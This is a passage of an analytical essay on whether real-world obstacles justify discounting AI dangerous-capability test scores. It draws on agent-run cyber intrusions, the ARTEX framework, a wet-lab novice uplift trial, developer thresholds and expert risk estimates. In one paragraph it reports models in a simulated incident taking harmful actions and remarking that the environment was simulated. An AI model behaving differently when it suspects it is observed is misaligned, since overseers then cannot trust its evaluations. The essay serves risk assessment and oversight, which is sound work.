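It also covers only attacks the agency had seen by November. Good practice can't patch a zero-day, and Google counted 22 that attackers had exploited in August 2026, Otto reports, up from about 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. One month doesn't establish a trend, and the figure may partly reflect better detection, but it suggests that the emphasis on old flaws describes the easiest attacks of 2026 better than it describes all of them. In early December, Britain's NCSC sounded more worried in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability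 demands a response* (2026), a post on how progress at the frontier "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### The attacks nobody reports

The real success rate is almost certainly lower than four in five, which would be remarkably high for any attacker. An organisation that suffers a break-in has a strong reason to call the authorities, but one that blocks an agent may not notice the attempt or may not think it worth reporting.

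Suppose agents attacked 200 Swiss organisations and got into four, a success rate of 2%. If all four victims reported the attack and only one of the other 196 organisations did, the agency would have the same record it has now: five cases and four break-ins. Nobody knows how many Swiss organisations the agents attacked, so the true success rate could be anywhere from a few percent or less to 80% or more.

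Those who argue that friction limits the danger are right that published cases overstate how often agents succeed, perhaps enormously. But there were four victims whatever the success rate. If the true rate was 2%, a 98% failure rate still did not keep attackers out of two critical-infrastructure operators.

Some omissions have the opposite effect. Victims are more likely to notice a noisy attack than a quiet one, so a careful attacker's successes may never be recorded. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's own agents broke into had not noticed. Amazon and Google learned a great deal from attackers who had left their own servers exposed, and people that careless may also be worse than average at getting into well-defended networks. So the published evidence that agents mostly hit easy targets comes disproportionately from the attackers who were easiest to catch.

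Even official reports can describe attempts as successes. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), dated 13 November, attributes to the tool an attack on users of a cloud backup service that "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) published the text of the same notice six days later. In that version, the attack resulted in "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts. The difference matters for the friction debate because the first wording could mean 2,250 successes, while the second is compatible with none.

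Reports also lag behind attacks. Martin wrote in September, and again on 3 November, that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly found flaws. On 24 November the British agency said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. An assessor who had treated the lack of an observed rise as evidence that friction was holding attackers back would have had to withdraw that argument within weeks.

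Much of the detailed evidence comes from companies that sell security products and benefit if customers are alarmed. On the day Google announced the automated attack, it also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes its own AI defence product. The following week, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, released a study of agent-run campaigns on a page that lists 15 of the firm's related products and services. These companies also have the best view of what attackers do, and the British, Swiss and American agencies, which have nothing to sell, similarly describe familiar weaknesses, faster attacks and plenty of noise. However, the agencies want organisations to improve their security, so they too have a reason to stress successful attacks.

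### What noise is worth to defenders

If agents are noisy, friction should protect organisations most by helping defenders detect attacks, because a failure that defenders notice can end the campaign. The field reports support the premise that agents are noisy. The British agency says the current frameworks are easy to detect. Unit 42's *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) tracked campaigns in which agents broke into several kinds of computing platform with standard tools and left distinct traces of how they worked. The traces matter because, as AWS points out, legitimate security testers use the same tools, so defenders do better to look for unusual behaviour than for the tools themselves.

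Detecting an agent helps only if someone acts in time. The FBI says some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access (control over parts of a system closed to ordinary users) in under three hours. If a company's staff review alerts every eight hours and an intruder sets off an alarm at the start of a three-hour attack, they will see the alarm before the attack ends only three times in eight. A company with someone watching all night could stop the same attack nearly every time.

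Detection by one organisation rarely ends a campaign against many, but it can protect everyone if it comes before the attack. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that the company had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its early discovery may have prevented this.

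Withdrawing a tool has done less. ARTEX's developer published it in July for authorised security testing and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies were already circulating. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a search of internet records from June to late November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and professional testers rather than attackers.

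Agents are also easy to detect partly because attackers have so far preferred speed to stealth, which presumably works well when most targets don't respond quickly. The British agency warns that future frameworks may put stealth first. An assessor who lowers a risk estimate because agents are easy to detect is partly assuming that attackers will keep preferring speed.

### Getting in and doing serious harm

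Breaking into a system is a step towards harm, and most published cases stop near that step. The Swiss attacks caused no major outage. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that some of the British incidents caused downtime, while others gave attackers a foothold for later activity by agents or people. The attacker in the AWS case copied complete sets of login details from several organisations and went after their backup systems, as criminals do before locking a victim's files and demanding a ransom. AWS does not report that the attacker got that far.

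The worst confirmed damage is serious for the people affected, but it falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. According to the FBI, criminals using ARTEX took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

That absence is hard to interpret. Friction may be stopping agents between the break-in and the catastrophe, where the steps are more specialised and harder to check. Or the attackers may not want a catastrophe, since most of those described here apparently wanted money or information. Many of them also used weaker models than the ones whose release is in question. On the attackers' ARTEX installations that researchers could examine, the most used models came from DeepSeek's cheap Flash family. The FBI says these models balanced ability against low cost and showed no visible safeguards when users presented the work as security testing.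 The record therefore shows how far friction holds back cheap models used mostly for gain, but not how far it would hold back GPT-6.2 Astra if it were used by someone who wanted to shut down a power grid.

There have been too few cases to settle the matter. If attackers had made 1,000 break-ins with agents and none had led to severe harm, the chance of severe harm per break-in could still be as high as 0.3%, because at that rate 1,000 harmless break-ins in a row would happen about one time in 20. The next 10,000 break-ins would then produce about 30 cases of severe harm. The true rate is probably far lower, but the reasons for thinking so come from what is known about power grids, hospitals and criminals' motives, not from the attack record.

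People are also still involved in most cases. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of an FBI announcement of 5 December, people still choose the targets and supervise the agents. The FBI named no victims and gave no number of incidents. So it is rarely possible to tell whether a campaign stopped short of serious harm because the agent couldn't go further or because its operator already had what they wanted.

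The count of harm may rise because some intruders still have access to the networks they entered. An intruder who has been in a network since October and done nothing can return with a better model or sell the access to someone with worse intentions. The organisations that came forward in Switzerland can close the way in, but others remain exposed until they notice the intrusion.

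## Laboratory biology: test scores against hands-on results

The public record of cyberattacks includes few failures, so it can't show how much friction lowers an attacker's chances. Biology offers a better measurement. In the summer of 2025, researchers had 153 novices work in a real laboratory, gave about half of them access to AI models that had beaten most experts on written tests, and counted how many in each group could do the work. The models only gave advice, so the study measured uplift (the extra success people have because an AI helps them), not the reliability of an agent working alone. The experiment is still the strongest evidence that test scores can overstate danger.

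Mistakes are harder to detect and recover from in a laboratory than on a network. An intruder learns within seconds whether a password works, but somebody growing cells may wait days to find out that they are dying, and may not know which step killed them. Each attempt uses up materials, and a contaminated culture usually has to be thrown away, which can wipe out weeks of progress. Some of the skill is manual or visual, such as keeping a sample sterile or judging whether cells look healthy. Laboratory work mostly lacks the quick, easy checks that let an attacker turn many bad attempts at a software task into one good one.

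### The eight-week trial

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI.

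Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and let them try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Three core tasks simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence and used a virus that can't reproduce by itself.

The table shows the share of each group that succeeded, as reported in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial.

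| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA, a form of genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of completing them by about three quarters, or raising it from about 7% to 17%.

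AI helped more with the smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked within the tasks. It also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. The difference in success rates at that task narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among the people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%). In an unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

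A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely. The trial was too small to support a firmer conclusion. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

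### How far the tests were from the bench

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks.

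Dividing the on-screen result of 4.16 by the bench result of 1.42 gives a discount of about a factor of three, the closest anyone has come to measuring it. The figure is rough because the two studies used different people, tasks and measures of success, and the interval around the bench result alone is consistent with any factor from 1.6 to 5.6.

Experts expected a much smaller gap. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the outcome. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%.

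Before and after learning the results, the forecasters in the survey also estimated the risk that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Although the result surprised most of them, the median fell by only a third, from 0.3% to 0.2%, presumably because novices with chatbots were only part of what they were worried about.

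### What stopped the novices

A lack of manual skill explains only part of the result. The researchers expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without AI. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they learned more from watching somebody do the work than from reading about it.

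Assembling the DNA was much harder, and a lot of that task is working out which fragments and chemicals are needed. The models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first orders sooner but got the materials right about as often as the internet group. Novices often can't spot such errors, though a specialist would have noticed many of them.

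This affects how long a discount based on the trial would last. A lack of manual skill and slow feedback will still hinder a novice who has a better model, but analysing sequences is computer work, and models have been improving quickly at that. Hong and colleagues point to newer systems, trained specially for biology, that make far fewer errors of this kind. They warn against using their result to estimate the worst case, or what people could do with AI tools connected to automated laboratory equipment.

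The participants also may not have got the best out of their models. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though doing so might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. Righetti thinks the trial may understate what AI can do in the real world, both for this reason and because other people can take months to build useful tools around a new model. But those who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so encouraging people to use it more might not have changed much.

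The compounding argument also fits these results poorly, because multiplying the success rates of separate tasks would have underestimated how many novices in the internet group completed all three core tasks by a factor of three. Participants had to succeed with the cells before they could try to produce the virus, so the 12% of the group who produced it had completed two of the tasks. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at the other two, about 2% of the group would have completed all three. The actual figure was 6.6%, because those who succeeded at one hard task were more likely to succeed at the other.

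### Trained people, groups and longer campaigns

The trial's participants had little or no experience, but someone who wanted to make a weapon might have a biology degree. The biosecurity review suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the benefit, but the trial excluded anyone with much experience.

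There seems to be no comparable hands-on trial of trained biologists. Righetti considers such trials essential but much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define. The misuse that developers have reported, however, involves trained people. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

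A real group could also work together, which the trial forbade. If ten novices with AI pooled their results, one person's DNA and another's virus would count towards the same project. At the trial's success rates, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them would assemble the DNA and an 86% chance that at least one would produce the virus. The chance that the group would do both is about 70%, compared with 5% for one person working alone.

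Ten novices without AI, however, would have a chance of about 60%. More people and more persistence can overcome many practical difficulties in a laboratory, but they help groups without AI almost as much. An assessor deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much it adds to a group's chances, and by these figures a mid-2025 model added little. The answer would be different for a model that could help with a step that no number of novices could complete without AI.

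These calculations overstate the novices' abilities in other ways. The novices were given a laboratory and materials, some of the work was simplified, and they did not have to combine the tasks into a single project. The virus was also easier to produce than influenza. Somebody working in secret would have to find the equipment and buy the materials without attracting attention, and the trial did not test whether AI advice would help with that.

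### How developers read the evidence

Anthropic distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological capability, CB-1 for help making known weapons and CB-2 for help making novel ones. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and Anthropic released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable models. Anthropic has therefore not used the difficulty of laboratory work as a reason to relax safeguards against known weapons, although the only large hands-on trial found no significant benefit for novices.

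The CB-2 judgement rests mostly on the model's own limitations rather than on a discount for friction. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 still has several of the weaknesses that kept an earlier model below CB-2, and that they limit how well it can replace scarce experts. In June, Anthropic judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons. Anthropic was less sure about people who already had expertise, the group for which hands-on evidence is missing.

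In November, Anthropic again concluded that a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model to write scientific reports. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report, for this model or earlier ones, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. According to Anthropic, the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

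So the model saved people much more time, but their plans remained hard to carry out. This is roughly the pattern of the 2025 trial, except that this time many of the participants were skilled. The feasibility score is a grader's opinion of a written report. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, where they might have turned out better or worse than the graders thought. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, which Anthropic says didn't necessarily reflect the model's abilities, so a software update may remove some of the friction.

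Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each major release, agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not said what score would have put it above. Models have improved a little with each release, and Mowshowitz is not convinced that this method will give advance warning when somebody finds a way around the models' weaknesses.

Safeguards also affect who can test the models' limits. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the public version has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations can apply for the less restricted one. The people with the freest access will mostly be trained scientists, and nobody has measured how much they gain at the bench. OpenAI tested its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, on tasks that included help with laboratory protocols, and rates it High but not Critical for biology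 and chemistry.

Hands-on trials are slow compared with model releases. Righetti's team needed four people for more than a year and $1.9 million, and developers launched four new leading models during the trial. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether assessors are still interpreting written tests correctly. In between, developers would rely on the written tests, and would tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial found more uplift than expected. They couldn't do this with open-weight models, which they can't recall after release. Righetti also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they're needed, because the filters take months to develop.

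Active Site plans to repeat its trial but doesn't appear to have published a repeat with 2026 models. After seeing the first results, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to finish in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A trial would need about 650 people in each group, more than eight times as many as in 2025, to have a good chance of telling 11% from 6.6%. A larger difference would be easier to detect. If a repeat found that 25% of novices finished with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters said they would put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.7%, more than double their original estimate.

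## When an assessor may discount a test score

The novice trial measured the gap between written tests and laboratory work in biology. Assessors of cyber risk have no comparable measurement. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI developers, lists how to translate test performance into risk as an open question. Assessors therefore use their judgement for each model.

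### How assessors have handled the gap

After Claude Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute did not discount the score but limited its claim. Because the range had no defenders, the Institute wrote that it "cannot say for sure" how the model would do against well-defended systems. Anthropic similarly says, in a system card passage that Huang quotes in a newsletter, that the model can attack "at least small-scale enterprise networks with weak security posture". Neither organization treats the missing defenders as evidence that well-defended networks would withstand an attack, and Anthropic restricted the model's release despite this uncertainty.

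Before it had finished testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached Critical, the level that concerns attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI confirmed that rating in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), even though Irregular, the outside tester, had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI relied partly on tests by its own experts, who had the model attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel without giving it ideas or directions. The model built a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the protections in the released one. An assessor could have discounted the result for that reason. OpenAI instead asked the model to adapt its attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours, so the missing protections delayed the agent but did not stop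 it. A sceptic could still object that the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and that OpenAI's experts tried two, although Irregular also found new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI distrusted the result because it suspected that some of the flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different one. OpenAI built a new test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, rather than lowering the score by an estimated amount. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test.

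Google DeepMind has come closest to writing a discount into its rules. Its policy sets "critical capability levels", each with a lower alert threshold to show when a model may be getting close. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that the company then revised its method to look more directly at expected real-world harm and less at capability in isolation. Under the new method, which the company calls "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach the threshold, although it had done significantly better than its predecessor on one set of biology questions and about equally well on another.

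Google DeepMind moved the alert level because the model's answers, though mostly accurate, lacked the detail that a poorly resourced group would need, and because preliminary results from a randomised laboratory trial suggested that written advice might do little to help novices. But its explanation doesn't include how far the level moved, so outsiders can't judge whether the evidence supports the change. The company kept its safeguards in place. As a safety margin, it also treats a model as though it might have reached a critical level whenever it can't rule that out.

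Doubts about whether test results carry over to real use can also count against a reassuring result. Anthropic re-created one of its 2026 incidents in a simulation and found that two newer models took harmful actions less often than Claude Mythos 5, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. That might mean the models would behave better around real targets. Anthropic declined to rely on that inference and said it was "cautious" about how far the results carried over. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made it less certain.

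European rules leave some room for judgement but favour caution. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, developers assess the gravest risks throughout a model's life, including after release. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the tiers they use to decide whether a risk is acceptable must include safety margins. These margins are meant to absorb errors that nobody has noticed. A developer that uses a friction discount to bring a model just under a tier uses up part of the margin, leaving less to protect against a test that understated the danger.

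### Friction inside the threshold

An assessor may have nothing left to discount if the developer's threshold already accounts for the difficulty of attacking real networks. Meta's first cyber threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum reports it, is the automated takeover of a corporate-scale network that follows best practice, for example one with every patch installed and extra login checks. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to hardened targets. Both definitions already include much of that difficulty. Success on an undefended range is therefore weak evidence that an agent has reached such a threshold, and the assessor has to find better evidence. If the agent succeeds on a hardened target, the evidence is strong, and discounting it because real networks are hard to attack would count the same difficulty twice.

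Amazon's threshold concerns help that would let a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. It doesn't specify a target, and an attacker can do this work on a private copy of the software, so obstacles on a victim's network hardly affect that work. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", so its assessors must estimate how far friction would reduce the harm.

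Even a definition that mentions defences leaves room for argument. The Frontier Model Forum finds little consensus on what counts as best practice in security, so two assessors could disagree about whether the same test network was hardened. An optimistic assessor could discount the score by deciding that the target was too weakly defended.

According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, which the company publishes in regular reports. This lets assessors consider friction openly alongside other factors. It also makes it harder to tell how much they discounted a test score for friction, because a judgement that overall risk is low may rest on friction, safeguards, the model's behaviour or some mixture of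 them.

### Failing an easy test

In 2024, developers often didn't need to discount test scores explicitly, because their models failed the tests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an "inability argument", the claim that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British institute, explains how a developer could make this argument for cyberattacks. The developer identifies the ways a model could contribute to serious harm, designs test tasks to represent each one, specifies the test conditions, and explains how the results support the main claim.

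The argument treats friction as a safety margin. If the test tasks are easier than the real ones, an agent that fails them would presumably fail in the field too, and the assessor doesn't have to estimate how much harder the field is. Gemini 3 Pro's cyber results are an example. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the older version of Google DeepMind's test but completed none of the 13 in the newer version from start to finish. The company concluded that the model had set off the alert but hadn't reached the critical level.

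An agent's failure on a test is reassuring only if the test was easier than real use and the testers tried hard enough to get the agent to succeed. The British institute's agents had no internet access and no human help. If an agent fails because it lacks a tool that any attacker would have, the failure is not evidence that it can't do the task.

When a model passes, the argument no longer holds, because success on an easy task doesn't establish success on a hard one. This is why the AI Security Institute's wording after Mythos Preview is right. If the range had no defenders, an assessor is correct to say that we don't know whether the model could attack a defended network. Concluding that it couldn't would discount the score by 100% on the basis of missing evidence.

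### Experts who turn scores into probabilities

Once models pass the easy tests, someone has to estimate how much the results matter. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a small trial of one method. Researchers asked experts how likely attackers would be to create working malware with help from a model that reached a given score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The experts thought the models available then gave slight help, and that a model able to solve the whole set would give meaningful help.

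Murray and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, extended the method to the whole chain of an attack. Their nine human experts worked on one scenario, in which a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million breaks into small and medium-sized companies and demands a ransom. For each factor in the model and each level of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, a highest and a lowest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. Each expert gave about 50 such sets of estimates. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again, and a computer drew thousands of random samples from the answers to produce a range for the total damage.

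Friction affects risk by lowering an attack's chances of success. In this scenario, a gang without AI has a 60% chance of getting into a company, a 50% chance of then running malicious code and a 70% chance of then gaining higher privileges, or a 21% chance of doing all three. A perfect agent could therefore raise the gang's chance of completing these steps by a factor of less than five, and friction can at most cancel that increase.

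The experts' discussions show why their estimates differ so much. Some argued that an agent able to do hours of skilled work would greatly help attackers move through a company's network, while others argued that its trial and error would set off alarms. Some thought that success at raising privileges depended mainly on the victim's defences, while others pointed out that most small companies have terrible ones. The experts also expressed doubt differently. If they adjust for disagreement, they should give wider ranges when their estimates are far from the group's average. The correlation between range width and distance from the average was 0.38 on average, and ran from 0.08 to 0.8 for individual experts. One expert estimated that attackers with AI would do only a third as well on one factor as attackers without it, apparently after overlooking the starting figure.

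The researchers had a language model play five experts with different backgrounds to cover the other eight scenarios. In the scenario that both groups worked on, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attacks were up to 70% lower. Overall, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in risk than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

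In one scenario, the simulated experts discounted so heavily for friction that the estimated risk fell below the level without AI. They judged that the tools of 2025 would get in the way of a leading state's espionage unit and might mislead it. Murray and colleagues attribute part of the fall to a technical fault, in which the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the starting figures had, and this lowered the averages. The result is also implausible, because a skilled unit that found an AI tool unhelpful would stop using it. The simulated experts half acknowledged this when they said such a unit could limit the friction. Friction can cancel the help that AI gives to an attacker who is free to ignore it, but it should rarely push the risk below the level without AI.

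Google DeepMind translates scores into money. Working with specialists, its staff took more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the past 15 years and estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI might automate. Friction is counted as work that people have to redo. If an attack costs $1 million and an agent could do $600,000 worth of the work almost free, it cuts the cost by 60%. If people have to redo a third of the agent's work, the saving drops to 40%. The share of work redone is easier to check than a probability of catastrophe, because a company can observe how often its own staff redo an agent's work. Attackers may have to redo more, since defenders are trying to stop them.

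Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, because AI risk modelling is new and their method has many limitations, including the scarcity of public data on failed attacks. The method is still useful to an assessor considering a discount, because the assessor would have to state which factor friction reduces and by how much, so other experts could object.

### One score, two attackers

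Suppose an agent takes over an undefended range in 30% of its runs but is known to succeed in only 3% of runs on real networks. Whether an assessor should treat it as a tenth as dangerous depends on the attacker.

A criminal gang that extorts companies has time to negotiate with only 30 victims a month. At a 30% success rate and $168 a run, the Zero Energy price, it needs 100 runs a month, for $16,800. At 3% it needs 1,000 runs, for $168,000. The cost per victim rises from $560 to $5,600, but a gang that collects $50,000 from each victim would keep going. It extorts 30 victims a month either way, so the lower success rate does not reduce the harm.

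The result changes if exposure is what limits the gang. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability h of leading the police to the gang's servers and ending its business. The gang can then expect p / ((1 − p)h) victims before it is shut down. If h is 1 in 1,000, that is about 429 victims at a 30% success rate and 31 at 3%, so the same discount now removes 93% of the harm. The SaferAI team's experts disagreed on a similar question. Some expected ransomware gangs to attack far more often once AI did the tedious work, while others thought the gangs would hold back because more attacks would draw attention.

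The discount seems fully justified for a spy who wants the documents of one ministry, where defenders catch half of all failed attempts and shut the spy out for good when they do. By the detection formula, the spy's chance of eventually getting in is 46% if each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and 6% if each has a 3% chance.

But a government spy can raise the agent's success rate and make its failures harder to detect. If a skilled operator holds back the agent's noisiest actions, so that defenders catch only 10% of failures, the chance of succeeding before being caught rises from 6% to 24%. If better tools and a larger computing budget also triple the agent's success rate to 9%, that chance rises to 50%, which is more than the assessor would have estimated without any discount.

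All of this assumes that each attempt at the ministry has the same 3% chance of success. The 3% average could also come from an agent that succeeds half the time at 6% of ministries and never at the rest. In that case the spy's overall chance can't exceed 6%, however patient the spy is or however closely they supervise the agent, and an assessor can safely discount the score. An assessor who knows only the average would need repeated runs against several defended networks to tell which case applies.

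### What a discount should have to show

An assessor should measure the discount before applying it, because neither common sense about friction nor a few failed runs can show how large it should be. Suppose the agent with the 30% score fails all ten of its runs on a defended copy of the range. An agent with a true success rate of 26% would do that about one time in 20, so ten failures support almost no discount. To rule out a success rate above 3% with the same confidence, the testers need 99 failures in a row. At $168 a run, that costs about $16,600, which is little for a company that trains such models, though building the defended networks costs more. The runs also have to cover several networks, because 99 failures on one network show only how hard that network is.

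An assessor also needs to specify which attacker and target a discount applies to. The Frontier Model Forum finds that developers' frameworks concentrate on people with little skill and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. Evidence about novices can't replace evidence about more skilled users. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for technically trained users, while it gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes made things worse. A public release reaches both kinds of user, so an assessor who measures a large discount for novices and a small one for specialists has to base the release decision on the smaller discount, not an average.

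An assessor should base any discount on the attacker's budget rather than the tester's. In its browser and kernel tests, OpenAI gave Astra web access, its highest reasoning effort and up to 64 helper agents. On ExploitGym, another of its tests, the model worked offline under a cap on tokens. Those limits were sensible because they made the test safer and harder to cheat, but an agent that runs out of tokens has been stopped by a limit the testers set. The budget should also cover a whole campaign. OpenAI says that it assesses cyber risk "at the operation and campaign level" and includes repeated attempts in its threat model, so a discount based on single runs would not reflect the risk the company is assessing.

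Anyone who corrects a score for friction should also correct it for weak elicitation, since the two errors can cancel out. Developers may well make only the first correction, because those that want to release a model have much more reason to look for ways their tests overstate the danger than for ways they understate it.

An assessor can easily count safeguards twice, partly because people also call them friction. OpenAI writes that refusals, blocks and bans create "meaningful friction" for anyone seeking help with biological weapons. Suppose agents succeed a tenth as often in recorded attacks as in tests. Some of those attacks failed because an AI company closed the attackers' accounts, as Anthropic did during the 2025 espionage campaign. Say safeguards account for a factor of five and the victims' networks for a factor of two. An assessor who applies the tenfold discount and then another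 fivefold discount for safeguards would put the risk at a fiftieth of what the test implies, when it is a tenth. Murray and colleagues avoid this by assuming that attackers have full access to the model's abilities, which leaves the effect of safeguards to be estimated separately. Separate estimates also show how much risk would remain if someone released an equally capable open-weight model.

Finally, an assessor who discounts a score should record the date and the model the discount applies to. Google DeepMind took the laboratory trial into account when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, although the participants had used an earlier Gemini model. The company disclosed this and fairly called the results a useful signal. But a result about one model becomes weaker evidence with each new model, so an assessor should say in advance what would end the discount, such as a new model, better software for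 running agents, or an incident in which the predicted obstacle didn't hold.

The novice trial comes closest to meeting these conditions, closer than any published cyber discount. It measured the gap for a specific group of people on specific tasks, at a known time, and the researchers turned off the safeguards. It falls short on elicitation, since many participants did not get as much help from the models as they could have.

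### The cost of triggering too early

One objection is that assessors will hardly ever be able to meet such strict conditions. In practice they would have to take every score at face value, and models would cross thresholds long before they became dangerous in the field. The resulting precautions can hinder useful work. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks, initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and warned that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defence. If the model couldn't have hurt well-defended organisations anyway, defenders went without a useful tool unnecessarily. A company whose thresholds trigger falsely with every release will also be tempted to rewrite them, and outsiders will stop paying attention.

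How early to apply safeguards depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is 20 times as bad as applying unnecessary ones, safeguards are worth applying whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. If it is only twice as bad, the chance must exceed 33%. The "cannot rule out" rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind amount to acting at a low probability, which makes sense for the harms their thresholds describe but would make less sense for a threshold about petty fraud.

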